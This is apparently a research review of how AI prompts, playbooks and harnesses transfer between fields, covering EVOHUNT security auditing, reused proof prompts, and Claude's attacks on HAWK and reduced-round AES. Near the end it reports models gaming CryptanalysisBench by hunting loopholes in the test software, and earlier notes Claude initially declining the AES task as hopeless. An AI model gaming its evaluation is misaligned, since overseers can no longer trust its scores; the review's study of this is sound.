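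An improver also needs a way to test its changes. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) let an improver rewrite its own tools and notes while it worked on a software agent. When the improver could only read records of past runs, no later version of the agent beat the first on validation tasks. When it could try a draft on a training task before submitting it, the agent's score on new tasks rose from 34.0% to 41.1%. Each result comes from a single evolution run.

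Their theory explains why rereading is not enough. Suppose a failure has two possible causes, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. Let β₀ measure how alike the existing records would look under the two causes, from 0 (the records settle it) to 1 (they are useless). Then:

- With rereading alone, the chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least λ(1 − λ)β₀².
- With n new tests, each with an overlap of at most ρ, the best possible chance of error is at most ½β₀ρⁿ.

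If the causes are equally likely and β₀ is 0.8, an improver that only rereads, without running tests, will be wrong at least 16% of the time. Three tests with ρ = 0.5 lower the best achievable error to 5% or less. An improver that learned with Lean, where a test takes seconds, could therefore lose much of its advantage in a field where each test needs an expert.

### Moving notes and skills

Several newer studies move written memory or skills between fields, with mixed results. All six transfers in *From Memory to Skills* improved performance, by an average of 3.93 points, and four also reduced costs. But the smallest gain is equivalent to only one extra task out of 39, and the largest to two, so the consistency of the gains is more persuasive than any single gain.

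*GDPevo* (2026) tested skills across three business domains: customer records, resource planning and finance. Skills that an agent learned from worked examples lowered its score in five of six transfers, by as much as 5.0 points when it applied finance skills to resource planning. Skills learned from feedback on the agent's own attempts were more general but helped less in the domain where the agent learned them. Each domain had only five training tasks and five test tasks, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

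*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that memories from other kinds of programming helped coding agents on average, and helped more as the pool covered more domains. In one failure, an agent applied a routine for writing files in R to a C++ project, where it could not work. Numerical rules have a similar problem. The driving agent in *REINS* (2026) stores rules so that it can avoid consulting its language model at every decision. When the researchers moved its memory between real and simulated traffic, the agent initially had to consult the model 86.2% of the time, because the thresholds in its rules fitted the old data.

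### EVOHUNT: a playbook for weaker models

*Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) is the most carefully controlled study of a security playbook. Its system, EVOHUNT, keeps the model and the harness fixed and changes only the playbook. It learns from 813 public advisories about serious flaws in open-source software, published from 2023 to 2025. The test set contains 371 advisories from January to April 2026.

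The playbook starts empty. In each round, an audit agent examines up to ten new cases and a few old ones, once with the best playbook so far and once with a challenger. An evaluator compares the findings with the advisories, which the audit agent cannot see. The system keeps the better playbook, and a reviser edits it to produce the next challenger. After 38 accepted revisions, the playbook from GPT-5.4 was 1,616 lines long and the one from GLM5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, was 2,177.

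To help a weaker model, the researchers froze the finished playbook and added an adapter, a second, shorter file that also starts empty. The weaker model works through training cases with both files in its prompt, and a reviser looks for places where the model departs from the procedure. The reviser may edit only the adapter, and it must write general guidance on carrying out the procedure rather than fixes for particular cases. A length limit keeps the adapter from copying the playbook. A new version of the adapter is kept if it does not do noticeably worse on a small validation set.

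The students were two models from the Qwen3.6 family. A match means the agent identified the same component and root cause as the advisory.

| Model | Empty playbook | GPT-5.4 playbook and adapter | GLM5.1 playbook and adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B: matches out of 371 | 9 (2.4%) | 19 (5.1%) | 24 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B: of which full working demonstrations | 8 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: matches out of 371 | 4 (1.1%) | 7 (1.9%) | 17 (4.6%) |
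| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: of which full working demonstrations | 4 | 3 | 7 |

If the runs are treated as independent, the gains from the GLM5.1 playbook have 95% intervals of about 1 to 7 points for the first student and 1 to 6 for the second, so neither gain is likely to be due to chance. But the size of the second student's gain depends on the verifier. Its successes rose from 4 to 17 on the looser measure but only from 4 to 7 on the stricter one, and six of the 17 matches had no usable runtime evidence.

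Differences between the playbooks may explain the students' results. Under GPT-5.4's playbook, the agent keeps three to six parts of the program under consideration and judges for itself which to drop. GLM5.1's playbook spells out every pass and repeats, more than thirty times, instructions to enumerate everything or continue auditing. Wang, Ng and colleagues argue that a weaker model needs these explicit instructions because it cannot supply the judgement itself. Another possible explanation is the change of harness. GLM5.1 and both students ran in OpenCode, while GPT-5.4 ran in Codex, so only GPT-5.4's playbook had to change harness as well as model.

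EVOHUNT shows that an auditing playbook can transfer between models, but not that it helps with anything except auditing. The reported scores are for the playbook and adapter together, so the adapter's share is unknown. EVOHUNT also does not compare the transferred playbook with one evolved by each student, a generic one, or an expert one. Ziyue Wang, a co-author, told Help Net Security (*A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security*) that many of the best expert workflows are proprietary. Cloudflare's published audit playbook could now serve as the expert comparison.

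### Do procedures travel better than wording?

The usual argument that procedures transfer better is that they leave out task-specific answers. *FailForge* (2026) supports this argument. Coding agents retried tasks they had failed, with either a hint tailored to the task or a written skill for investigating it. The hints worked better on the tasks they were written for, but the skills kept 59.3% of their benefit when used on other tasks in the same project, compared with 20.8% for the hints. The hyperagent results also suggest that procedures transfer better, since the improver transferred but the task agent mostly did not.

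But written procedures usually contain domain knowledge as well. Knowledge about particular kinds of flaw makes up 83% of GPT-5.4's audit playbook and 87% of GLM5.1's, and only 234 and 284 lines are about workflow. Most of either file would be useless for theorem proving, and the R routine in the C++ project suggests that irrelevant material can do harm. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mixing to the scoring. Running code in a sealed container is useful almost anywhere, while the choice of container suits one benchmark, but both earn the same reward and end up in the same code. The paper's system evolves the general and specific parts separately.

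A harness also has more parts than a prompt, so it can overfit its training tasks in more ways. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues tried evolved harnesses on 34 held-out tasks from the same benchmark, scores changed by +1.2 points for one model, zero for another and −1.4 for a third. In *TransHarness* (2026), a harness from one popular optimiser scored 69.0%, against 73.2% for the harness it was supposed to improve. These failures happened without any change of field. Tuned prompts also overfit, as the one that grew from 5 lines to 103 did, so the problem is not specific to procedures. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tries to prevent overfitting by drawing every training batch from five benchmarks in different domains.

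The form of a procedure also seems to affect how well it transfers. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) found that skills drawn from a single subtask transferred more reliably than those drawn from a whole run, and that skills written as text transferred better than those written as code. This suggests that playbooks transfer better than harnesses, although the Darwin Gödel Machine's coded designs did well when moved from the harder benchmark to the easier one.

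Success with a new model is weak evidence of success in a new field. In *Branch2Skill* (2026), skills moved to other models added between 10.7 and 31.8 points, while a skill moved from one set of competition mathematics problems to another added between 2.8 and 3.5. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks were different and the second had less room for improvement. Still, *VeriSkill* (2026) also reports gains of 15.3 to 43.7 points when a skill for proving programs correct was moved between models. None of the tests between fields showed gains that large, except where the hyperagents improved from a score of zero.

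None of these studies moves both a prompt and a procedure between the same two fields, so there is no direct evidence yet on which transfers better. The results do suggest that short, general instructions about how to work and check that work transfer better than the rest of the prompt or playbook containing them.

### The missing experiment

Nobody in these studies took a playbook from theorem proving to software auditing or back. EVOHUNT's loop could do it with modest changes. One model in one harness would evolve a playbook on Lean theorems and another on audits, with the same number of rounds. The verifiers, Lean and a running test, would be reasonably alike. For the direction from mathematics to auditing, the test would need these arms:

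| What the agent receives for an audit | What the arm is for |
|---|---|
| Empty playbook | What the model does unaided |
| Handwritten generic playbook | The value of ordinary good advice |
| Whole Lean playbook | Verbatim reuse |
| Workflow part of the Lean playbook | Whether the mathematics gets in the way |
| Adapter alone | What the model learns about auditing during adaptation |
| Lean workflow and its adapter | The adapted procedure |
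| Auditing playbook | The tuned competitor |

The result depends on the adapter-only arm, which is the arm most likely to be left out. A reviser that works on audit cases could add its own auditing advice to the file, as could a person adapting a prompt. The contribution from mathematics is the score with the Lean workflow and its adapter minus the score with an adapter alone, provided both adapters had the same length limit and number of revisions.

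A separate test would transfer the improver, EVOHUNT's reviser, from theorems to audits. The reviser works from fixed, handwritten instructions, so it would first have to be set up to keep notes and build tools while it worked on theorems. It would then start on audits with an empty playbook and be compared with a fresh reviser. Scores after 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds would be more informative than a final score, because the hyperagents' head start had mostly disappeared by the end.

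It would also help to know whether agents follow the borrowed procedure. *Skill Transfer* (2026) labels each step of a run with one of six roles that apply in any domain: setup, execution, validation, recovery, output and other. If the Lean playbook works because it teaches checking, agents with it should validate more of their findings before reporting them. If their scores rise without more validation, the improvement would need another explanation.

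EVOHUNT evolved each playbook only once, so a playbook's performance may be partly due to luck. Three playbooks per domain would be a sensible minimum. EVOHUNT's two campaigns cost roughly $1,400 in total, so the six needed for two domains would cost around $4,200 before testing. The number of test cases is a bigger obstacle. With match rates as low as EVOHUNT's, detecting a rise from 6% to 9% would take about 1,200 cases per arm if the results were not paired. Tests using planted flaws of moderate difficulty would need far fewer cases.

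## Reported reuse of prompts from mathematics

The researchers who reused OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt for proofs worked on much harder problems than most tasks in the controlled experiments. However, each of their papers reports a success without a comparison run, and none includes more than a few sentences about the prompt.

### Another conjecture about cycles

The case closest to the original is Ulyanov's proof of Sabidussi's compatibility conjecture. According to the conjecture, if at least four edges meet at every point of a graph and a closed tour runs along every edge exactly once, the edges can be divided into cycles so that no cycle contains two consecutive edges of the tour. Ulyanov reports that GPT-5.6 Pro produced the proof after two iterations of a prompt similar to OpenAI's and a couple of hints.

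Much of the graph theory in the original prompt would still apply here. The definitions of a graph and a cycle are nearly the same, and so are some likely mistakes, such as a closed path that repeats an edge. This case therefore provides little evidence about whether the general instructions help without the specialised ones.

The two proofs also share some mathematics. Ulyanov gives each edge one of four colours, written as pairs of binary digits, so that every colour appears an even number of times at every point. OpenAI's proof produces eight sets of edges, labelled by triples of binary digits, with the same evenness property. For some graphs, Ulyanov's theorem reduces OpenAI's eight sets to five. If the hints drew on OpenAI's proof, some of what transferred was mathematics rather than the prompt. Ulyanov does not describe the hints or say whether the first iteration failed.

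*Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers. Part I* (Kintali, 2026) proves the original cycle double cover conjecture with help from Codex, which worked from a different, four-stage strategy of Kintali's own. Like OpenAI's proof, it ends with sets of edges labelled by binary triples. If Kintali and Codex found it without knowledge of OpenAI's proof, the July prompt was not the only way to find such a proof. But both proofs date from the same month and are so alike that they may not be independent.

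### A template for mathematical analysis

Berner, Herr and Jorgensen reused the prompt in a different branch of mathematics. They study the Kaczmarz algorithm, which reconstructs an unknown vector from a series of measurements by correcting its estimate one measurement at a time. A frame is a set of vectors that guarantees a stable reconstruction. Some sequences work for the algorithm without being frames, and the paper examines which properties of frames they still have. The graph theory in OpenAI's prompt is not useful for this question.

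The instruction to assume that a proof exists also fits badly, because Berner and colleagues did not always know which answer to expect. They construct two sequences of the same general kind, only one of which can swap roles with a companion sequence in the reconstruction formula. A model told to prove that the swap always works would have been trying to prove something false. The researchers do not say how they handled this instruction.

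The team labels the results that came from AI. In the heading of one lemma, for example, they state that ChatGPT-5.6 drafted the proof and a human revised it. These labels include the model but not the prompt, so readers can't tell which proofs came from the borrowed template. The team used at least seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, some of which came out during the project. They also report a few arguments that the AI began but could not finish.

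Berner and colleagues suspect that explicit calls for subagents are becoming obsolete. They did not test this, but there is reason to think they are right about the wording, because OpenAI says the "ultra" setting of GPT-5.6 already coordinates four agents by default. OpenAI reports that this setting produced better results in less time than a single agent on tests of web research, software security and command-line work, but used more tokens.

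Parallel agents can therefore remain useful even when prompting for them no longer makes a difference. A prompt's transfer gain may shrink, even if its advice was good, because the software around the model (the harness) now does what the prompt asked for. Some researchers now ask whether the harness itself still makes a difference. The bibliography of *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists a November 2026 talk at Stanford titled "Does the harness still matter?"

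### The harness behind the encryption proof

The encryption result is further from graph theory and draws less directly on OpenAI's prompt. Scientific American describes Ananth and Sahai as working from a bespoke UCLA system. Ananth and colleagues more modestly say that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, running in Codex, used "harness ideas" that the researchers developed from the UCLA Moonshot Harness and an OpenAI document, the cycle double cover prompt. Under the definitions used here, this is method reuse from two sources.

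Fourteen people at the University of California, Los Angeles, built the Moonshot Harness. Its principal investigators include the mathematician Terence Tao and Sahai, so Sahai already knew the system well when he co-wrote the encryption paper. According to Scientific American, the harness is meant to help models pursue and critique possible solutions.

It was independently tested in June 2026, a month before OpenAI released its prompt. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten solved but unpublished research problems from different areas of mathematics. Each system had to work without human help for up to 24 hours. At least two expert referees graded each solution without knowing which system had written it.

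Three of the systems relied mainly on the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's entry was the model with a short prompt. The Moonshot Harness and ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, ran the model inside a harness. Comparing the three is close to a controlled test of what a harness adds. The table gives the verdicts and costs for the first three problems.

| Problem | Short prompt | Moonshot Harness | ProofCouncil |
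|---|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | Minor revisions, $13 | Minor revisions, $189 | Minor revisions, $49 |
| Discrete geometry | Minor revisions, $12 | Minor revisions, $562 | Minor revisions, $86 |
| Discrete probability | Rejected, $16 | Rejected, $637 | Minor revisions, $712 |

On the first problem, the referees found the Moonshot Harness's solution similar to the one from the short prompt. On the second, all three systems adapted the proof of a closely related result that the problem's author had published. On the probability problem, the Moonshot Harness relied on a false lemma, while ProofCouncil produced a correct argument that the referees considered new.

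Abouzaid and colleagues conclude from the ten problems that a harness can improve on its base model, but at a substantial cost. The Moonshot Harness cost $4,799 to run and the short prompt cost $117, so the same money would have paid for about 41 runs of the short prompt on every problem. Those runs might have done as well, but only if someone could pick out the correct proofs, and the referees needed two days to grade only 39 solutions.

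### Two routes to the same proof

Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, reports that steering the same model by hand led to the same result as Ananth and Sahai's. Ragavan first asked the agents to brainstorm and pursue a range of approaches. They settled on a promising encryption scheme, but for several rounds they could prove only weak limits on how often two eavesdroppers would both read the message. Ragavan then pushed them to drop their elaborate method and look for a proof using simple spectral bounds, which limit how much a matrix can stretch a vector. They found the full proof in the sixth two-hour round, after about 12 hours of work by the model.

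The two proofs were nearly identical. Both schemes encode one bit in a group of n qubits (the units of quantum information), and the key selects the measurement that reveals it. Two eavesdroppers can both be right half the time by agreeing on a guess. Ragavan proved that they can improve on this by at most about ½ × 2^(−n/2). Ananth and Sahai's limit was √2 times as large because they used half as many keys. Ragavan found only one other substantive difference, in the proof of one lemma. The three researchers later merged their papers and kept both versions of that lemma.

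This agreement suggests that the result owed much to the model's own abilities and the existing literature. The Moonshot Harness was not essential, because Ragavan did without it. First Proof showed a similar pattern on its geometry problem, where three systems took the same approach, starting from a closely related published result. In the encryption case, too, the scheme had already been published but lacked a stronger proof.

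But the strategies differed less than it seems. Ragavan's agents also started with several approaches, and the ultra setting ran them in parallel. When the agents concentrated on an unproductive method, Ragavan redirected them, which OpenAI's prompt assigns to the lead agent. Ragavan may therefore have carried out much the same strategy by hand. The merged paper describes both searches as extended conversations with the authors, so Ananth and Sahai's run was not fully automatic either.

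Even if the strategies had been completely different, two successes would be weak evidence about their relative value. If each strategy works 90% of the time, both would succeed in 81% of such comparisons. If one works 95% of the time and the other only 40%, both would still succeed in 38%. Two successes are therefore only about twice as likely when the strategies are equally good as when one is much better.

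The papers were submitted three hours and 18 minutes apart, but this doesn't show how far apart the searches were. The comparison is also subject to a selection effect. Ragavan and Sahai both heard the problem in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Anyone else in the audience who tried the same model and failed would have had nothing to submit, and if only one side had succeeded, nobody would have reported a comparison.

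Repeated runs are much more informative because they give a success rate that can be compared with another prompt's. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) ran an agent eight times on a conjecture that mathematicians had recently disproved. The prompts asked the model to propose a plan, write the proof and review it, and contained nothing specific to the problem. Seven runs produced correct disproofs by varied routes. In the eighth, the agent identified an unresolved gap in its own argument. Eight runs are few, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from 47% to almost 100%.

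### One method for many problems

Some methods have documented uses in a much wider range of fields than any borrowed prompt. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps its search strategy in the harness. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the next round starts from the best ones. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. Google has also used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in its data centres, simplify a chip circuit and speed up the training of its AI models.

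The loop stays the same across all these uses, but someone has to write a new evaluator for each problem. The method also needs a score that rises as the search gets closer to an answer. Such a score exists for packing spheres or speeding up a program, but not for proving Sabidussi's conjecture, because a proof missing one step may be no closer to completion than no proof at all. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that a search strategy can transfer from mathematics to engineering when both have the same kind of verifier, but it provides little evidence about problems without one.

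*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing either the evolutionary loop or the background information in the prompt made results worse on two mathematical problems. The paper reports no such test for the engineering tasks, and the teams that borrowed OpenAI's prompt did not test what each part contributed.

OpenAI's First Proof entry used a prompt made for reuse, with about 80 words of fixed text and a space for the problem. The organisers changed only the problem between computability theory and von Neumann algebras. The fixed text requires a complete and rigorous proof, with a proof or careful citation for every intermediate statement. The model must work very hard and not return until the proof is complete, and the text ends with layout instructions. It doesn't mention agents, a registry of approaches or blocked routes. The main ideas it shares with the later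 two-page prompt are mostly the demand for persistence and the refusal of partial answers.

This template worked in several fields, but not all of its instructions were effective. The referees found missing or incorrect references in at least eight of the ten solutions, despite the request for careful citations. They also noticed that AI solutions in general tended to be careful about routine steps and vague about the hardest ones.

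Leech and colleagues report that by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372 of them (9%). OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

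Engadget reported that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, which is consistent with these modest costs. One of the exceptions was a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI says did not come from its standard procedure.

The release can't show how much the wording of the prompts mattered. Readers can separate the fixed text from the problem-specific text only in the ten cases where OpenAI published the prompt, and all ten are successes. OpenAI could easily have used only the problem statement for a random half of the 4,000 problems and a longer prompt for the rest, which would have measured the difference in success rates to within about two percentage points.

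### What the success stories leave out

The October release is unusual because the number of attempts is known. In August, OpenAI published solutions, each costing less than $2,000, to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. A success rate also depends heavily on which problems are included. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% success rate in October with 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

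The same problem is worse for papers that borrow a prompt, because nobody knows how many attempts there were. Suppose 100 teams add OpenAI's instructions to their own problems and the instructions have no effect. If the model solves 9% of the problems without them, about nine papers will credit the prompt, and the other 91 teams will probably publish nothing. A growing list of successes could therefore mean only that more people are using the prompt.

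Researchers sometimes report that AI did not help them, but usually in papers about projects that eventually succeeded. *On Erdős Problem 767* (2026), a paper on graphs, reports that GPT-5.5 Pro could not provide useful mathematical help at first, so the researchers proved several cases themselves. They then gave the model their results and asked for a general conjecture. Its first suggestion was wrong, but a later one became the paper's main theorem. The project did not involve a borrowed prompt, but if it had ended at the first stage, there would have been no paper to report the failure.

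The reported cases also differ in too many ways to show how transfer changes with the distance between fields. The models changed along with the fields, and the paper on frames appeared in November, after its authors had gained access to several newer models. If the prompt seems to work as well in analysis as in graph theory, the newer models may be making up for a prompt that suits analysis less well. Du and Chung took the prompt furthest from its original field, to machine-learning experiments, but they also rewrote it the most.

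First Proof asked participants in an informal experiment after its June test for complete transcripts of their exchanges with the models and a record of the resources they used. A paper that credits a borrowed prompt could usefully supply the same, along with the prompt's exact text, every failed run and any hints. Nobody can repeat Ulyanov's search, for example, without the hints.

Some of the missing comparisons can still be made. The GPT-5.6 models' knowledge probably ends months before the proofs of Sabidussi's conjecture and the encryption result appeared. As long as OpenAI keeps these models available, anyone can block their web access, give them the same problems, and compare how they do with the borrowed instructions without hints, a plain prompt, and a generic prompt. Twenty runs with each prompt would almost always distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 40%. Each comparison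 would measure only what the borrowed text added for one model on one problem.

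## From mathematics to cryptanalysis

Almost all the teams that borrowed OpenAI's prompt used it to look for proofs. Anthropic has come closer to using one research method for both mathematics and security. In July 2026 it published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. The approach was much like the one behind its mathematical results that summer, with many agents, runs that lasted days, and a person who mostly told the model to keep going. Anthropic's accounts don't describe copying a prompt from one field to the other, so at most it reused the method.

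### Two attacks found in July

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and verifying the attack on HAWK took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

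The harness let several worker agents exchange messages and gave them Python, the mathematics software Sage and published papers on cryptography. The human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points on which HAWK relies. The operator mostly managed the project, for example by advising the agents on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. In OpenAI's prompt, the lead agent is responsible for advising the other agents on how to keep track of ideas.

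The run also shows the value of letting agents disagree. Two workers looked at the idea that became the attack. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and after more messages they agreed. If the harness had treated the rejection as final, the search might have missed the attack.

The attack used a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but not that anyone could find one. For HAWK-256, a small version the designers offered as a challenge, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, which would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according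 to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

Cryptography Engineering (2026), cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. Patiently trying many known tools should also suit other fields that have plenty of tools and too few people to try them all.

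The second target was the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles each message in ten rounds, and researchers study weaker versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Another Anthropic researcher built a scaffold in which Claude proposed hypotheses and ran experiments to confirm or refute them, then asked Claude for an attack better than the best known.

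At first Claude would not engage with the problem, and its early runs ended with reports that AES was too well studied for anything easy to remain. The researcher replied that models tend to think such problems are impossible, so they don't try, and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own harness to tell its agents to search for genuinely novel ideas, and soon had some for attacking six rounds of AES.

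The researcher next asked why Claude was not working on seven rounds, and after that sent only three substantive messages. The first complained that Claude was still looking for simple attacks, the second refused to let it switch to a different cipher, and the third repeated that the aim was hard findings and not "low hanging fruit". Three days later, Claude found the central idea, which removes a guess with 256 possible values from the previous best attack. The new method needs extra computation elsewhere, so the final speed-up is between 200 and 800 times, depending on how it is measured. By then Claude had written about a billion tokens, also at a cost of roughly $100,000.

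Neither result affects any deployed system, because HAWK was only a candidate and the AES attack doesn't reach the full ten rounds. Even against seven rounds, the attack would need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing under one key.

### The same encouragement in other fields

Anthropic's staff sent very similar messages in mathematics. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. Sumner mostly sent variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

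The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. This attempt didn't prove it, but raised the share of those zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says in a footnote that a prompt with similar encouragement helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra.

A milder version appeared in quantum computing. When Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits in October, it tended to prefer well-known approaches and to doubt its own apparent improvements, according to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*. To counter this, the researchers' set-up required Claude to develop several different approaches in parallel, and they occasionally prompted it to think more broadly.

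Some mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve have also reported that encouragement seemed to help, though these are only impressions. The harness, not the language model, decides when an AlphaEvolve search ends, so if encouragement does help there, it must improve the changes that the model proposes. In the AES work, by contrast, similar words could have helped merely by keeping the model from stopping early.

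The messages also serve different purposes, and only some of them are encouragement. "Keep going" changes when the model stops, while "Believe in yourself" is about its chances of success. Most of the AES messages changed what counted as a result by ruling out easy attacks and other ciphers. They are close to the list in OpenAI's prompt of things that do not count as a proof, and to the strict definitions of a valid finding that software auditors use. A test of cheerful phrases alone could find no effect and still miss the kind of message that mattered for AES.

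### Do models underrate themselves?

Goedecke argues in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* that such messages work because models have become able to solve long-standing problems before learning that they can. Anthropic suggests a similar explanation for the Riemann attempt, since a model's training data is full of statements about how hard open problems are and how limited AI is.

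Goedecke compares this with an older failure on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. With ten disks, the solution takes 1,023 moves. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write them all out on the grounds that this was impossible by hand, although language models can easily produce a list that long. Models now do such chores reliably, and Goedecke expects their reluctance about research to fade too, as AI discoveries enter the training data. If it does, prompts will no longer need to tell models to aim high. OpenAI's explicit call for subagents may already be unnecessary.

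But a model that is willing to attempt a problem may still be unable to solve it. Goedecke describes a small Qwen model that had been edited to remove its tendency to refuse. It attempted the puzzle with eight disks and failed about halfway through. This was one informal trial on a weak model, but the same result is to be expected whenever a model correctly predicts that it can't solve a problem. Goedecke also links to an experiment that strengthened a direction associated with "motivation" inside a larger Qwen model, but this doesn't show that a sentence in a prompt would have the same effect.

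In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues on flawed code, wording that led models to expect a flaw produced almost as many extra false alarms as extra detections. A model told that it is brilliant and must find something publishable may behave similarly, and a false claim about AES takes far longer to expose than a false alarm about a short piece of code.

The evidence also has the same selection problem as the reports of borrowed prompts, because Anthropic published the runs in which encouragement came before a discovery.

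### More confidence or more time?

Suppose an agent gives up after one attempt to find an attack, and that attempt has a 2% chance of success. If a message makes the agent try 50 times but changes nothing else, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The message would look very effective even though each attempt was no more likely to succeed.

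Nobody can separate these effects in the AES run, because the prompt, the harness, the target and the compute all changed within a short time, and there was no second run in which only one of them changed. The first message led Claude to rewrite the harness, which changed the instructions every later agent received. The target then moved from six rounds to seven, and the search went on for days.

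A benchmark from the same month shows how much extra time can help when the instructions stay the same. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 191 cryptanalysis tasks, normally with two hours for each. It then gave Claude Mythos 5 sixteen hours with the same instructions. On 49 schemes with known practical attacks, the model's successes rose from 42 to 47. On the harder tasks, counting each version of a scheme separately, they rose from 119 to 164. This increase reflects 57 new successes, offset by 12 failures where the shorter run had succeeded.

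On about 49 of those 57 tasks, the model had located the weakness in the two-hour run. It used the extra time to find a workable method, finish a computation or debug its code. So a message that only prevents an early stop could plausibly produce large gains. The AES search, however, didn't produce the idea itself until several days in. Extra time may help less with that kind of problem, or it may be the only thing that helps, and the benchmark doesn't show which.

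The instructions in *CryptanalysisBench* would make a good test of persistence. *CryptanalysisBench* tells every agent that the algorithm it is attacking can be broken efficiently, and that it is not done until it has won. For the strongest schemes, nobody knows whether the first statement is true. On those tasks, most of the models judged the scheme secure and then spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test software. GPT-5.5 was the most aggressive, running hundreds of scripted sessions at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 usually built its own copy of the scheme, tried a real attack and then conceded.

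This looks like the harm one would expect from asserting that an answer exists, but Fluri and colleagues didn't run the tasks without the assertion. A better experiment would use four conditions:

| Condition | What happens when the agent wants to stop | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | It stops | The model's own judgement of when to quit |
| Plain, restarted | The harness restarts it with a neutral "continue" until the budget is gone | Extra time alone |
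| Encouraged, restarted | The same, but with a message that it is capable of the task | The words, at equal compute |
| Strict goal, restarted | The same, but with a neutral reminder of what does not count | A clearer definition of success |

The difference between the middle two conditions is the effect of encouragement itself. The tasks should include some sound schemes, and the scoring should count false claims as well as successes. Most laboratories cannot afford to repeat a $100,000 search dozens of times, but searches on the benchmark's weakened schemes cost far less, and a program can check the answers.

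### Trusting the results

Checking the answers was the part of the July work that transferred least easily. The HAWK attack recovers keys from the small challenge version in a few hours, so anyone with the code can check it by running it. Nobody can run the AES attack, which is claimed to take fewer steps than an older attack that also can't be run, so a mistake in counting the steps wouldn't show up in a test.

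Anthropic says that the model took about a week to discover the AES result, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it. Staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to validate the claim and preparing the paper. In Cryptography Engineering, Green is more cautious about the speed-up and notes that it might disappear if somebody worked out every detail of a real implementation. Green also writes that models are better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones.

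The difference between the two attacks is not one between mathematics and security. Mythos Preview later found an attack on LEA, a cipher for small devices, with an aim similar to that of the AES work. It applies to 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds, but it needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages, where the best previous attack needed 2⁹⁸, and it runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. That makes Anthropic much more confident in it, even though the model found it more recently and the researchers had not finished studying it.

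Encouraging a model therefore has different consequences for different problems in cryptanalysis. A researcher working on LEA can tell an agent to aim as high as it likes because a test will reject the failures, but an expert has to check every ambitious claim about seven-round AES. A team that borrows a persistent search strategy for a problem like this should first plan how it will check the results, because the model can probably produce claims faster than the team can read them.

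### Does mathematical ability predict cryptanalytic ability?

*CryptanalysisBench* is the best public measure of how well general-purpose models attack ciphers and related schemes. It draws mostly on candidates from four US standards competitions and has three tiers:

- **Tier 1** contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks.
- **Tier 2** contains 142 schemes, nearly all without a known practical attack. Each appears at full strength and, where possible, in three weakened versions.
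- **The challenge set** contains seven well-known ciphers, cut down to a point where an attack exists on paper but is too costly to run.

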